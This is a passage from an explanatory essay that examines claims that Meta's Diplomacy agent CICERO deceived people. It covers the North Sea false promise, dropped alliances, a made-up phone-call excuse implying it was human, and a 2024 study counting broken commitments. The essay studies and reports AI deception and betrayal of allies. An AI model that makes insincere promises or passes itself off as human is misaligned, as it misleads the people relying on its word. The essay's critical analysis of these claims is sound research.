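The researchers also wrote the negotiation and punishment rules by hand, so the experiments do not show that agents would develop them. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020), agents had to learn whether to sign and keep contracts about giving gifts. Early in training they acted at random and often broke the contracts they had signed, which taught them to avoid contracts altogether. The researchers in that study had to force them to sign occasionally before they could learn that contracts were useful.

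More recent work with language models gives another reason for caution. *Internal vs. External* (2026) had groups of agents discuss what rules to adopt in three environments. In 30 trials, the agents never proposed paying to punish each other, though in about half the trials they proposed penalties for a central authority to impose. Punishment can also deter only agents that connect it with what they did. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) had language models play a four-player game in which they could contribute to a common fund. The option to punish raises people's last-round contributions by about 12 tokens, but it lowered the models' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Some models punished the most generous player in the first round, before anyone had done anything to deserve it.

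CICERO and DeepMind's agents cover different parts of the 2020 agenda. CICERO negotiated in English with people who thought it was human, but it had no commitment device and kept no list of its promises. Those promises had so little influence on the orders it submitted that it was closer to a Conditional Deviator than to an honest negotiator. DeepMind's agents could make contracts and enforce them, but they did not use natural language or play with people. Neither project tested whether a machine's commitment would lead a person to trust the machine.

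*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) combined language with enforcement in a much simpler game. Two language-model agents cross a four-by-four board of colored squares, paying for each move with a chip of the right color, and each starts without the color the other has. They can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but can also break these promises. In some games they first negotiate a contract in ordinary English. Another language model then either turns it into a precise list of payments, which both agents must accept, or rereads the conversation on every turn to decide whether the contract covers a move. Wyse and colleagues found that such contracts could produce better joint results than ordinary trading. Unlike in Diplomacy, both players can do well without anyone else losing. But each model played only with a copy of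 itself, and cooperation learned among copies can transfer badly to a different partner, as it did with the two DORA agents.

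## 2023 and 2024: what the game transcripts showed about CICERO's honesty

Meta released transcripts of CICERO's games with its article, so outsiders could check its claims about CICERO's honesty. Park, Goldstein and colleagues read the transcripts and concluded in *AI Deception* (2023) that CICERO was "an expert liar". The five researchers worked at MIT, Australian Catholic University and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Their survey covers more than a dozen AI systems, but they say the project began as a critique of Meta's claim that CICERO was honest. The journal *Patterns* published a version in May 2024.

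Park and colleagues say that an honest commitment requires the speaker to mean a promise when making it and then to carry it out. They accuse CICERO of failing at both, and also of lying about itself in a case that involved no promise. The evidence that CICERO made a promise it never meant is different from the evidence that it later dropped other promises, and Meta's design explains some of the cases much better than others.

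### A promise to defend the North Sea

Playing France in game 438141, CICERO suggested to Germany that one of them take the North Sea from England, and Germany agreed to do it. CICERO then offered England an alliance and promised to support it in the North Sea, which England gladly accepted. *AI Deception* (Park and O'Gara, 2023), a short summary of the survey, quotes CICERO's next message to Germany: "Move to the North Sea, England thinks I'm supporting him."

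A false promise like this can easily decide an attack. Suppose Germany uses a fleet and one supporting unit to attack an English fleet in the North Sea. If France supports the English fleet, the sides are equal at two against two and the attack fails. If France does nothing, England loses the region. England also has less reason to bring up another unit of its own if it expects French help.

Park and colleagues call CICERO's treatment of England premeditated deception. They argue that CICERO can't have changed its mind, because it made the alliance with England only after planning the attack with Germany. The order of the messages is strong evidence, but it does not establish what CICERO was planning when it wrote to England. CICERO replans after every message, so it could have switched to supporting England's fleet before it made the promise and switched back before it wrote to Germany again.

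*We Need To Talk About Cicero* considers this possibility and concedes that each message could have matched CICERO's plan at the time. It still calls that reading absurd, because England was misled and lost out either way. That is a reasonable judgment of what happened to England. But Meta's claim was about whether CICERO's messages matched its plans when it sent them, and two quick changes of plan would be compatible with that.

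CICERO might also have kept the same plan throughout. The attack was Germany's move, so it belonged to the part of CICERO's intent that covers the recipient's orders. CICERO could have intended to support England's fleet while urging Germany to attack it, in which case it would have misled Germany, not England. This seems less likely. The orders CICERO submitted would help confirm it or rule it out, but Park and colleagues describe the messages and not those orders.

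The simplest explanation may be that the language model wrote a message that contradicted CICERO's plan and the filters missed it. At the error rates Meta measured, its filter for contradictions would have passed about 760 of the 1,013 messages in the test sample, and just under 1 per cent of those (7 of the sample's 20 contradictions) would have been contradictions. At this rate, about 50 of the 5,277 messages CICERO sent in the league would have contradicted its plan when it sent them, slightly more than one per game.

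This estimate is rough because it relies on only 20 examples and ignores the other filters and any later improvements to CICERO. Bakhtin and colleagues report that the filter rejected about 19 per cent of the messages generated in live games, but not how many contradictions it missed. Still, by Meta's own figures, CICERO probably sent some messages that misstated its plan at the time, whether or not the North Sea promise was one of them.

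The promise could also have referred to turns beyond the next set of orders, since Park and colleagues describe it as an offer to defend England if anyone invaded. CICERO's messages about later turns do not come from its planner.

None of these explanations involves a plan to win England's trust with a fake alliance and exploit it a few messages later, and CICERO seems to have had nowhere to keep such a plan. Its planner searches for orders, not for a series of messages, and its value filter compares possible messages only by their effect on the current turn.

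The message to Germany describes England's false belief so exactly that it still needs explaining. When CICERO's language model writes to Germany, its input includes the conversation with England. It had also learned from the messages of people who plotted against each other and told their accomplices. So the message could be a good imitation of a human schemer even if CICERO had not planned the deception beforehand. This explanation is an inference from CICERO's design, and the messages alone cannot confirm it.

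A record of CICERO's intents from that turn would be much better evidence. Researchers have to ask human players whether their messages are honest. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Diplomacy players labeled each message they sent as true or false, and the recipients recorded whether they believed it. In one conversation, Italy lies about whether it has been lying, which nobody could have known for certain from the text. CICERO's equivalent of these labels would be the intent it gave its language model, but Park and colleagues report no intents for any of their cases.

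### Agreements that CICERO dropped

In the same game, CICERO agreed with England to set up a demilitarized zone, an area that both sides promise to keep their units out of. It soon proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. In another game, CICERO played Austria and attacked Russia despite their non-aggression agreement. Park and colleagues took that example from a 2022 tweet by Haydn Belfield.

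Park and colleagues write that CICERO "systematically betrayed its allies" when alliances no longer helped it win. They give no figures to support "systematically", but the description roughly fits CICERO's design, which does very little to hold it to an agreement once attacking is worth more than keeping the peace.

Agreements such as a demilitarized zone are especially weak because they are meant to last. When CICERO agrees to stay out of a region for several years, it may intend to stay out this spring, but it has made no decision about the fall. One reader quoted in *We Need To Talk About Cicero* suggested that when CICERO promises to keep Galicia demilitarized, it may just be using a phrase that winning players use in that position. This is probably close to the truth for later turns, but it goes too far for the current turn, because expert ratings showed that messages followed the plan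 more closely when the model received it.

The same essay also objects to the second half of Park and colleagues' test, because a person can break an agreement without having been dishonest. Its example is someone who agrees to share an apartment and then gets a dream job in another town. Most people would forgive the change of plan if the person says so at once and gives the other time to find somebody else. On this view, keeping every promise is too strict a requirement, and what matters is whether the speaker had a good reason to withdraw and gave fair warning.

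CICERO does badly by that standard too, because its value filter tends to block warnings to allies. Bakhtin and colleagues compare such warnings to announcing "rock" before a round of rock-paper-scissors. That reasoning makes sense for an opponent, but the player here may have relied on CICERO's word an hour earlier. The essay's claim that CICERO never warned anyone is probably too strong, given Andrew Goff's account of it openly announcing attacks, though nobody has published a count.

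CICERO hides its plans using a filter that Meta built, which predicts how the recipient would respond to each message. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* mistakenly cites CICERO as a system that learned to hide its plans without an explicit model of its opponents.

### The phone call and the excuse to Russia

During one game, CICERO's servers went down for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, CICERO replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan, one of its designers, posted the exchange on Twitter because she found it funny.

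This statement would be false whatever CICERO planned to do, and the intent couldn't prevent it because an intent contains only orders. Meta's list of blocked phrases was meant to stop such inventions, but it evidently didn't cover a phone call.

Park and colleagues suggest that the lie may have helped CICERO by making the other player more likely to trust it as a human. In their appendix, they say more definitely that CICERO's goal was to win by building up trust. CICERO's design suggests a simpler explanation, which is that its language model had learned to write like human players, who offer excuses when they disappear from an online game for ten minutes. It would probably have produced a similar excuse even if it had nothing to gain. The value filter might have selected one excuse over another, but only if they led to different predictions about the player's next orders.

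However, the false belief that CICERO was human did serve a purpose for Meta, which wanted to see whether CICERO could pass as a person. An excuse about a girlfriend helped with that, even if CICERO had no reason of its own to invent it.

CICERO's explanation to Russia is a less obvious example of the same problem. After the attack, Russia asked why Austria had betrayed it, and CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to take some safe gains in Turkey and then attack Austria. This could be true, because the planner predicts what Russia will do, and an expected attack would be a good reason to strike first. But the language model receives only the planned orders, without the predictions or values that led to them. It therefore wrote an explanation that a person might give, which may or may not match the planner's calculation. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the model had little ability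 to explain the reasoning behind a complex set of moves.

An ally deciding whether to forgive an attack needs to know the reason for it, because a player who attacked out of fear may make peace once the fear is gone, while one who attacked for an easy supply center will do it again. Russia could not rely on CICERO's explanations to tell which kind of player it was facing, even when everything CICERO said about its next move was accurate.

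### Does deception require beliefs?

Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than the truth. Under this definition, the deceiver doesn't need beliefs or goals of its own. They chose it because researchers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs or goals, and because they think deception harms the victim either way. A later survey with the same title, *AI Deception* (2025), also looks beyond human psychology and bases its definition on studies of animal signaling.

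Traditional definitions of lying ask for more. On the usual account, a liar says something they believe to be false and intends the listener to believe it. The philosopher Roy Sorensen has a broader one, on which it is enough to assert something one doesn't believe. CICERO has no obvious beliefs about most subjects, but its current plan and its predictions could count as beliefs about what it and other players will do. The cases then come out differently:

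| | Saying what one believes false, to mislead | Asserting what one does not believe |
|---|---|---|
| **North Sea promise** | A lie if CICERO did not plan to support England when it wrote, and meant to mislead | A lie if CICERO did not plan to support England when it wrote |
| **Demilitarized zone** | Not a lie if CICERO planned to stay out at the time | Not a lie for that turn; probably a lie for later turns, which it had not planned |
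| **Explanation to Russia** | A lie only if the planner had expected Russia to keep the peace, and CICERO meant to mislead | A lie if the planner had not expected an attack |
| **Phone call** | Not a lie, because CICERO had no belief about where it had been | A lie |

CICERO's statement about the phone call is the most plainly false of the four, but it is not a lie under the usual definition because CICERO has no representation of where it has been or whether it has a girlfriend. Either the definition has to allow a system to lie about things it does not represent, or this kind of false statement needs another name.

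Park and colleagues offer several answers to people who insist that deception requires beliefs. Many philosophers are functionalists, who hold that a belief is whatever plays the right role in producing behavior, so an AI system might have beliefs without resembling a brain. On one version of this view, it is reasonable to say that a system has beliefs and desires if they help explain and predict what it does. A language model that is only playing roles, as others describe it, can still play a deceiver and leave the listener with a false belief. Even people who think language models only predict words can ask whether those words tend to give people true or false beliefs.

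The last point is the most useful because it can be tested without first settling what a belief is. The argument that goals help explain a system's behavior is weaker for CICERO than for many other systems. Researchers often have to guess why a language model says something, and describing it as having goals can help, but Meta has described CICERO's parts in detail. CICERO's frequent replanning and imitation of human talk explain the cases about as well as a desire to deceive does, and they also explain false statements that were unlikely to have helped it win.

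Park and colleagues also say that CICERO learned to deceive. Scimex's *Byte-size lies* gives their general explanation: a strategy based on deception turned out to be the best way to do well at the training task. This does not fit CICERO's training. Its language model received no reward for winning, and the self-play that did reward winning involved no messages, so CICERO could not have discovered in training that a false message earned more points. Imitation and replanning are more likely causes. The result may look the same to the other player, but the remedies are different, because better rewards would do little about a false excuse copied from human chat.

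### Four cases and no rate

Because Park and colleagues' definition of deception leaves out intentions, it depends much more on the word "systematic". If a person admits to meaning to deceive somebody, one false statement is enough to show deception. Without intent, the evidence has to show a pattern, including how often CICERO's messages led people to false beliefs and whether this tended to help it.

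Park and colleagues say they found numerous examples and describe "a clear pattern" of broken commitments, but they present only four cases in detail. Two are from the same game, and the other two had already appeared on Twitter. They do not say how many promises CICERO made in its 40 games, how many it kept, or how often people in the same games broke theirs. *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, a popular article by members of the group in The Conversation, goes further and calls CICERO a master of deception. In 2024, USC Viterbi reported that later research at the University of Southern California had found CICERO less deceptive than the people it played with.

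One clear example, even a hand-picked one, is enough to disprove a claim by Meta that CICERO never does something. Mike Lewis's tweet that CICERO was "designed to never intentionally backstab" comes close to such a claim. But he was describing what Meta had designed it to do, and he explained in the same tweet that its messages correspond to the actions it currently plans. To refute this, Park and colleagues would need a message that contradicted CICERO's plan at the time. Broken agreements are not enough, since Lewis had said himself that CICERO sometimes changes its mind. The North Sea promise is a good candidate, but confirming it would require knowing CICERO's intent when it made the promise.

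Meta also claimed that CICERO was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". A few examples can't refute or establish that claim, because "largely" concerns how often CICERO was honest, and neither Meta nor Park and colleagues had published a rate. In a summary for the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Park and colleagues nevertheless say that Meta's own game records show its claims to be false. A fairer conclusion is that the records show the claims to be badly incomplete. They gave the wrong impression to anyone who read "largely honest" as a promise that CICERO would keep its agreements.

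They also write that CICERO's repeated deception helped it win game 438141, where it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. One game can't show this, because CICERO may have won through its tactics, and it may have gained from betrayal because it was already strong. Meta has a little evidence in the other direction. Bakhtin and colleagues had an expert review what the filter for contradictions blocked in five games that CICERO played against itself, and the expert found no blocked contradiction that would have helped CICERO. But the sample is small, and copies of CICERO may respond to a lie differently from people.

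*We Need To Talk About Cicero* makes the stronger assumption that a player who occasionally deceives will do better than one who never does, and that CICERO's mix of honesty and deception must be close to the best one because it won so often. The paper acknowledges having no data on the best amount of deception. Its argument would also justify anything a successful player did, including CICERO's false claim to have a girlfriend.

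### A game in which lying is allowed

Diplomacy's rules permit every kind of lie CICERO told about its moves. Its opponents knew the rules, and many of them were presumably lying too, so criticizing CICERO for lying might seem unfair.

Diplomacy's rules permit lying, but Meta said that CICERO reached human-level play while being largely honest, and presented this as notable in a game where dishonesty is common. If Meta had said that CICERO lies about as much as a typical player, the transcripts would be unremarkable. Park and colleagues are right to judge CICERO by Meta's claim as well as by the rules.

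The players' consent also had limits. People who join a game of Diplomacy accept that England may lie about its plans for the North Sea, but the players in this league had not knowingly accepted that one of them might be a machine that claimed to have a girlfriend. The message would not have been unusual from a person, since people do invent excuses in online games. But an opponent who believes a person's false claim to have been on the phone is mistaken about something less important than whether the other player is human.

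Park and colleagues also blame the choice of game. They say an ethics board might have asked Meta to study cooperation in a collaborative game, since systems trained in competitive ones tend to become deceptive. A purely collaborative game would have removed much of the reason to lie, but also most of the problem that interested Dafoe and colleagues in 2020: how parties can trust each other when their interests partly conflict. A mixed-motive game in which everyone could gain would have been a better compromise, although Meta would have needed a comparable collection of human conversations to train on.

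They also argue that deception matters even in a system built for one game, because the research could contribute to deceptive products. A Meta spokesperson responded in an article carried by FinTech Weekly that CICERO was purely a research project, that its models were trained solely to play Diplomacy, and that Meta had no plans to use the research. The spokesperson added that the company shares its results so that others can check them and build on them responsibly. The spokesperson did not dispute the transcripts or defend the description of CICERO as largely honest. An outside expert quoted in the same article thought that deceit can sometimes be desirable in an AI system, because an honest answer may hurt someone's feelings or help them build a bomb. That is a reason to let a system withhold information or tell a kind lie, but it has little bearing on whether a system should keep a promise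 to defend a neighbor's fleet.

Meta had raised the subject of manipulation before Park and colleagues did. In the supplement to their 2022 article, Bakhtin and colleagues warn that similar methods could be used to defraud people in conversation, and they call for more research on safeguards before anyone deploys such methods. They consider the danger limited in CICERO's case because its intents contain only plans for a board game. They also say that the language model contradicted its earlier messages and invented moves, and they give an example of a contradiction. So *We Need To Talk About Cicero* is wrong to say that Meta mentioned no misbehavior. But Meta treated these errors as mistakes that might cost CICERO an ally's trust, and did not ask what they meant for the claim that it was honest.

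Lewis's 2022 remark that CICERO sometimes changes its mind is still the closest its designers have come to addressing the individual cases. It adequately explains the demilitarized zone and the attack on Russia, and it may explain the North Sea, but it does not apply to the phone call.

### How much "largely honest" can mean

Meta's design supports, at most, the claim that CICERO's messages about its own moves for the current turn usually match its plan when it sends them. Because of this sincerity, a player who asks CICERO where its fleet is going will usually get a more accurate answer than a random guess, and often a more accurate one than a human enemy would give.

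A promise is useful to an ally only if it still holds at the deadline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 97 per cent of CICERO's promises match its plan when it makes them, and that each later message in the turn has a 5 per cent chance of making it drop the promised order for good. If eight more messages follow, the ally can rely on the promise with a probability of

0.97 × 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.64

CICERO would be sincere 97 per cent of the time and reliable 64 per cent of the time. If only one more message followed a promise, CICERO would keep it 92 per cent of the time. Even perfect sincerity would raise reliability only to 66 per cent, while halving the chance that CICERO drops a promise would raise it to about 79 per cent.

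This is a problem for the test of trust as well as the test of commitment. A human ally can often judge how firm a promise is from how long the other player has stuck to a plan or how they reacted the last time a better offer came along. CICERO's messages give few such clues, because the language model writes with the same confidence whether an order is far better than the alternatives or the next message might overturn it. England, for example, had no good way to tell from CICERO's messages about the North Sea which kind of promise it had received.

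## 2024: experiments that separated CICERO's talk from its tactics

By 2023 nobody had published how often CICERO broke its promises, or tested a silent CICERO against people. But Meta had released the code, so outsiders could run the program. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan of the University of Maryland and eight co-authors first varied what copies of CICERO could say to each other, then ran 24 games in which people knew they were playing against it.

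Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded that CICERO wins through tactics and is worse than people at persuading and deceiving. They also found that CICERO broke fewer promises than people did, but people suspected it of lying twice as often.

### CICERO against copies of itself

In the first experiment, all seven players were CICERO. Three of them, chosen at random in each game, could send messages, and the other four played in silence. The researchers ran 60 games at each of three levels of communication. At the first level, the three talkers wrote freely, as CICERO normally does. At the second, only messages about game actions got through. At the third, the researchers sent random messages from old Diplomacy games, matched for the year and for the sending and receiving powers. These looked like ordinary Diplomacy talk but rarely fitted the position.

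Each game lasted 14 movement turns. The researchers then fitted a linear regression, which here estimates how many supply centers a player ends with as a sum:

centers = baseline + effect of the power played + effect of the communication level

The baseline was playing Russia, the median power, with random messages. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers (95 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 3.6). The best communication level, messages about actions only, added 0.2 centers (−0.5 to 0.9). Neither this level nor free conversation differed significantly from random messages.

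Wongkamjan and colleagues point out that the effect of the power played was 14 times larger. That ratio means little when the smaller number could easily be zero, and a good starting position does not make talk less useful to the player who has it. The interval is more informative. Seven players share 34 centers, an average of about 4.9 each, so a gain of 0.9 would be nearly a fifth of that. In these games, the experiment rules out a large benefit from meaningful messages but not a moderate one.

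The result is much weaker evidence about games with people. The published comparison is with random messages rather than silence. In Meta's simulations, a silent CICERO scored less than an equal share against talking copies, so silence may lower its score even among copies. The talkers also had few partners, since three talkers form only 3 of the 21 possible pairs of players, and some of those pairs, such as England and Turkey, have little to arrange early in the game.

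Copies of CICERO share a planner and a model of human habits, so they can predict one another fairly well from the board alone and need less conversation than people do. People can't do that, and may treat a neighbor who never answers, or who answers with nonsense, as an enemy. USC Viterbi therefore goes too far when it says these results suggest that negotiation plays little part in CICERO's talent. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed a better test, five to ten games between people and a CICERO limited to messages about moves, but left it for future work.

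### Recording plans, promises and lies

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited people from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. People filled 69 of the 168 seats, two to four in each game, and CICERO filled the other 99. The human players knew they would face a bot and had to guess which opponents were human. Each movement turn lasted ten minutes.

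Before each turn's talks, human players entered the orders they planned to give. For CICERO, the researchers logged the intent, which is the set of planned orders that its language model receives. They could then compare each player's first plan with the messages and the final orders.

That comparison required a program to identify which orders a message was about. The team used Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that represents a sentence as a diagram of who does what to whom. Annotators marked up 8,878 passages from the games that Denis Peskov and colleagues had collected for *It Takes Two to Lie* in 2020. About half, 4,412, contained nothing about moves ("Lemme think about your idea"). Only 598 described moves in full. The rest left out something a player could see on the map, such as a unit's location, or agreed to a proposal without repeating it.

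The team trained a language model to produce these diagrams. On a scale where 100 means a perfect match with the annotators' diagrams, it scored 66.6, up from 22.8 before any training on Diplomacy. The model was good enough to sort thousands of messages, but it still made many mistakes.

Suppose Germany has a fleet in the Skagerrak and plans to move it to the North Sea. England suggests Sweden instead and offers support. The researchers defined two outcomes:

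- Persuasion: the suggested action is in the recipient's final orders but was not in the recipient's first plan. England has persuaded Germany if the fleet goes to Sweden.
- Broken commitment: an action that the sender has promised, or agreed to, is missing from the sender's final orders. Germany has broken a commitment if it agrees to Sweden and then attacks Norway.

Neither definition depends on motives. If Germany sincerely agrees to move to Sweden but then has to defend Denmark against France, that still counts as a broken commitment. England also gets credit for persuasion if Germany moves to Sweden because of something Russia said.

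The researchers measured lies differently, by asking the players. Peskov and colleagues had done the same in twelve games, defining a lie as knowingly saying something false to deceive someone. In the 2024 games, people marked every message they sent as true, false or neutral, and every message they received as true or false. People could also count looser kinds of deceit as lies, such as being evasive about an alliance.

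CICERO could not label its own messages, so the researchers measured its broken commitments but not its lies. They also did not report whether each message matched CICERO's plan at the time, which would have directly tested Meta's claim about honesty.

Comparing messages with moves misses most lies. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), a later study using Peskov's twelve games, classed fewer than 1.7 per cent of messages as deceptive about moves. A sample of 1,000 messages from the same games contained 80 lies, so most lies must have been about something else, such as whether two players were really allies.

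### Twenty wins in 24 games

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. It also held most of the seats, so if everyone had been equally strong, it would have won about 24 × 99/168 ≈ 14. Chance alone would produce 20 or more wins about one time in a hundred. CICERO also finished with more centers on average than people did with every power:

| Power | People | CICERO | CICERO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Austria** | 1.0 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
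| **Turkey** | 1.1 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| **Russia** | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| **Germany** | 4.7 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| **England** | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| **France** | 6.7 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| **Italy** | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

Some of these averages come from very few games. People played England only five times, for example.

Wongkamjan and colleagues say the wins strongly suggest superhuman strategy. CICERO was clearly stronger than these players, but the conditions favored it. An average game had about four copies of CICERO and three people, and earlier experiments with no-press agents showed how badly a player can do when outnumbered by copies that play alike. People also had to enter plans, label every message and guess who was human during the ten minutes they had for negotiating. In Meta's league, where one copy of CICERO played against six people who had none of these extra tasks, it did well but did not have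 the best average among the regular players.

CICERO's win count doesn't show how much its talk and its tactics each contributed, because it used both in every game. Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues came closer to separating the two in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024), where they turned CICERO into an adviser called PHOLUS. In 12 games with 41 human players, they randomly gave each player suggested orders, suggested messages, both or neither on each turn.

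Novices accepted 32.6 per cent of CICERO's suggested orders but only 6.3 per cent of its suggested messages. Experienced players accepted 6.4 per cent of the orders and 3.4 per cent of the messages. In a regression on the centers that players gained each turn, suggested orders alone were associated with slightly better results, orders and messages together with the best results, and messages alone with worse results. This supports the view that CICERO's main strength is tactical, though its messages may have helped when players could also see its suggested moves. The effects were small, and the experiment could not measure trust built up over a game because the kind of help changed from turn to turn.

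In one of these games, a person playing Italy took Warsaw from Russia, and Russia asked why. PHOLUS suggested replies such as "I thought you were lying," an excuse that would have done nothing to protect Warsaw. The player ignored the suggestions and asked Turkey to support the army in Warsaw, which then held out against Russia's attacks.

### Who could change whose plans

In the 24 games of the main study, people and CICERO tried to persuade others in about 8 per cent of their messages. They succeeded at different rates:

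| Sender | Recipient | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| **Person** | Person | 21.1% |
| **CICERO** | Person | 10.9% |
| **Person** | CICERO | 8.6% |
| **CICERO** | CICERO | 7.0% |

The gap between people and CICERO is probably real. An attempt rate of 8 per cent implies roughly 180 attempts by people to persuade other people and 560 by CICERO, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The program was also fairly accurate at detecting persuasion. It was right in 81 per cent of the cases it reported, and it found 72 per cent of the true cases.

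It is less clear why CICERO persuaded people half as often. Its proposals may have been worse or badly explained, or people may have ignored them because they suspected a bot had sent them. The researchers could have separated these explanations by telling some players that a person's messages came from CICERO, or that CICERO's came from a person, but everyone in these games got the same information.

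Jonathan May, one of the study's co-authors, told USC Viterbi that CICERO "doesn't significantly react to what other players are saying". The rates support a milder version of this, since people adopted another person's suggestion about two and a half times as often as CICERO did. CICERO's planner uses the conversation to predict what others will do, but a friendly suggestion has little effect on CICERO's own orders unless the suggested move is good.

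These rates don't measure whether persuasion helped the person persuaded. England's false promise about Burgundy would count as a success if it got France to attack, so the table covers only half of the test for communication. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* also treats skilled deception as part of mastering Diplomacy. By that standard, CICERO's lower rate of broken commitments is a weakness, though Dafoe and colleagues would have had little reason to see it as one.

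### Correcting the count of broken promises

The program found broken commitments in 53 of the 6,960 messages that CICERO sent to people, or 0.76 per cent. It found them in 35 of the 2,276 messages that people sent to each other, or 1.5 per cent. But it often made mistakes. To check it, experts read 4,792 messages from people and CICERO:

| | Program: broken | Program: not broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts: broken** | 20 | 8 |
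| **Experts: not broken** | 19 | 4,745 |

Of the program's 39 reports, 20 were correct, a precision of 0.51. It found 20 of the 28 real cases, a recall of 0.71.

In one of its false alarms, Turkey offered to cooperate if Italy retreated from Serbia to Budapest. Italy replied, "I will do that if Serbia gets dislodged". The program parsed this as a promise to move to Serbia, so it counted a broken commitment when Italy did not move there.

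The simplest correction multiplies the reported number by precision to remove false alarms, then divides by recall to add the missed cases. For CICERO's messages to people, this gives

53 × 0.51/0.71 ≈ 38

or about 0.55 per cent of its messages. For messages between people, the corrected figure is about 25, or 1.1 per cent. Both rates fall by the same proportion, so people still break commitments twice as often per message.

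This correction assumes that precision is the same for both groups. Precision depends on how common broken commitments are, however. If CICERO breaks fewer, a larger share of the reports about it will be false alarms, even if the program reads everyone's messages equally well. It is more natural to assume that each group has the same recall and the same chance of a false alarm per honest message, which was 19/4,764, or 0.4 per cent. If *t* is the true share of messages with a broken commitment, then

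reported share = 0.714*t* + 0.004(1 − *t*)

For CICERO's messages to people, the reported share is 0.0076, which gives *t* ≈ 0.0051. For messages between people it is 0.0154, which gives *t* ≈ 0.016. With this correction, people break commitments about three times as often as CICERO:

| Sender and recipient | Reported | Corrected, equal precision | Corrected, equal false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
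| **CICERO to person** | 0.76% | 0.55% | 0.51% |
| **CICERO to CICERO** | 0.58% | 0.42% | 0.25% |
| **Person to CICERO** | 1.2% | 0.88% | 1.2% |
| **Person to person** | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.6% |

Both corrections still assume that the program is equally accurate on messages from CICERO and from people, but the researchers did not publish separate accuracy figures. The program had trouble with short replies such as "Sure" and with plans worked out over many messages, and people may write more of these than CICERO does. If its precision were 0.70 for CICERO and 0.35 for people, with equal recall, the difference in their rates of broken commitments would disappear. The precision and recall estimates also rest on only 28 real cases. CICERO probably did break fewer commitments per message, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

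An ally would also want to know what share of its promises a player breaks. The published figures instead count broken commitments as a share of all messages, including greetings and questions. If one message in twenty contained a definite promise, a player who broke commitments in 0.5 per cent of messages would be breaking one promise in ten.

CICERO also wrote more than people did, about 205 messages per game compared with 107. The program flagged about 1.3 broken commitments per game for each CICERO and 1.4 for each person. But more messages also produce more false alarms, and the equal-false-alarm correction lowers CICERO's figure to 0.7 while leaving the human figure at 1.4.

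### Why people trusted CICERO less

People marked 14.4 per cent of the messages they received from CICERO as lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of those from other people. In survey responses, 45 per cent agreed that the human players had communicated transparently, and 17 per cent agreed that the AI players had.

These suspicions are poor evidence that CICERO lied, because people were bad at recognizing lies. By their own labels, people told each other 45 lies, and the recipients caught five. Someone who marked 7.1 per cent of messages at random would have caught about three. Experts who reviewed a sample of the messages people had received agreed with only five of the 289 suspicions.

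People still suspected CICERO more. Knowing that the game included bots may have been enough to cause this. CICERO also sometimes contradicts itself or misdescribes the board, which can look like lying even when it promises nothing. It won most of the games too, so many of these people were losing to it. The study was not designed to separate these possible causes.

An agent can also keep all its specific promises and still be a bad ally. Suppose CICERO, playing England, tells France that it would like to work together and that its fleet is going to the North Sea. The fleet goes there, but next turn CICERO takes Brest with its army in Picardy, which it had never mentioned. The program would find no broken commitment, but France would have good reason to trust England less. Gu and colleagues noticed the same tendency in CICERO's advice. When a player showed interest in an alliance, PHOLUS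 sometimes recommended moves hostile to the proposed ally.

People also lied more often to CICERO than to each other. Of the 5,151 messages they sent to CICERO, 273 were lies (5.3 per cent), compared with 45 of the 2,276 they sent to other people (2.0 per cent), a ratio of about 2.7. Wongkamjan and colleagues report rates of 3.7 and 0.6 per cent, a ratio of about six, because they divide both counts by all the messages people sent. This exaggerates the difference, since people sent more than twice as many messages to CICERO as to each other.

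The researchers attribute the extra lies to people's belief that CICERO would not hold a grudge. If people did believe this, they were nearly right, since CICERO ignores earlier promises when it estimates a position's value. But people did not break commitments to CICERO any more often than to each other, so many of the extra lies must have been about something other than specific moves. In one example from the study, a person playing Italy falsely agreed to an alliance with CICERO, which was playing Turkey, but did not name any orders.

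CICERO could no longer rely on passing as human, as it had in Meta's league. The researchers used an F-score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for perfect identification, to measure how well people identified it. The average rose from 0.58 after the first movement turn to 0.81 at the end of the game. First-time players reached 0.77, and people who had met CICERO before did better.

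The final score is less impressive than it looks because, on average, about four of a person's six opponents were CICERO. Calling everyone a bot would have given a precision of 4/6 and a recall of 1, for an F-score of 0.8. Some of the improvement may have come from players realizing how many bots there were. The advantage of returning players is better evidence that people learned to recognize CICERO's style. Such recognition would let CICERO acquire a reputation from one game to the next, which could not happen in the league.

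### How the low rates fit the known deceptions

A rate below 1 per cent is compatible with the broken promises that Park and colleagues found in CICERO's league games. If CICERO broke commitments in the league as often as it did with people in 2024, about 40 of its 5,277 league messages would be broken commitments by the program's figures, or 27 to 29 after correction. The corrected figures amount to between two and three every four games, so a reader looking for examples would expect to find several.

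The program would also have missed most of the four cases that Park and colleagues described. CICERO's story about a phone call with its girlfriend and its excuse for attacking Russia contained no promise about a move. The program would probably have missed the demilitarized zone too, because it missed a similar case in the 2024 games, in which Germany and France agreed to keep their units away from their border and Germany then moved into the Ruhr. It could have caught the false promise to support England in the North Sea, if it read the message correctly and CICERO's orders did not include the support.

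USC Viterbi's summary that CICERO is less deceptive than people is therefore reasonable for promises about particular moves. But the study did not compare how often CICERO and people abandoned alliances, made up excuses or kept quiet about a coming attack. Park and colleagues' claim that CICERO "systematically betrayed its allies" is mostly about such behavior, so the 2024 rates neither confirm nor refute it.

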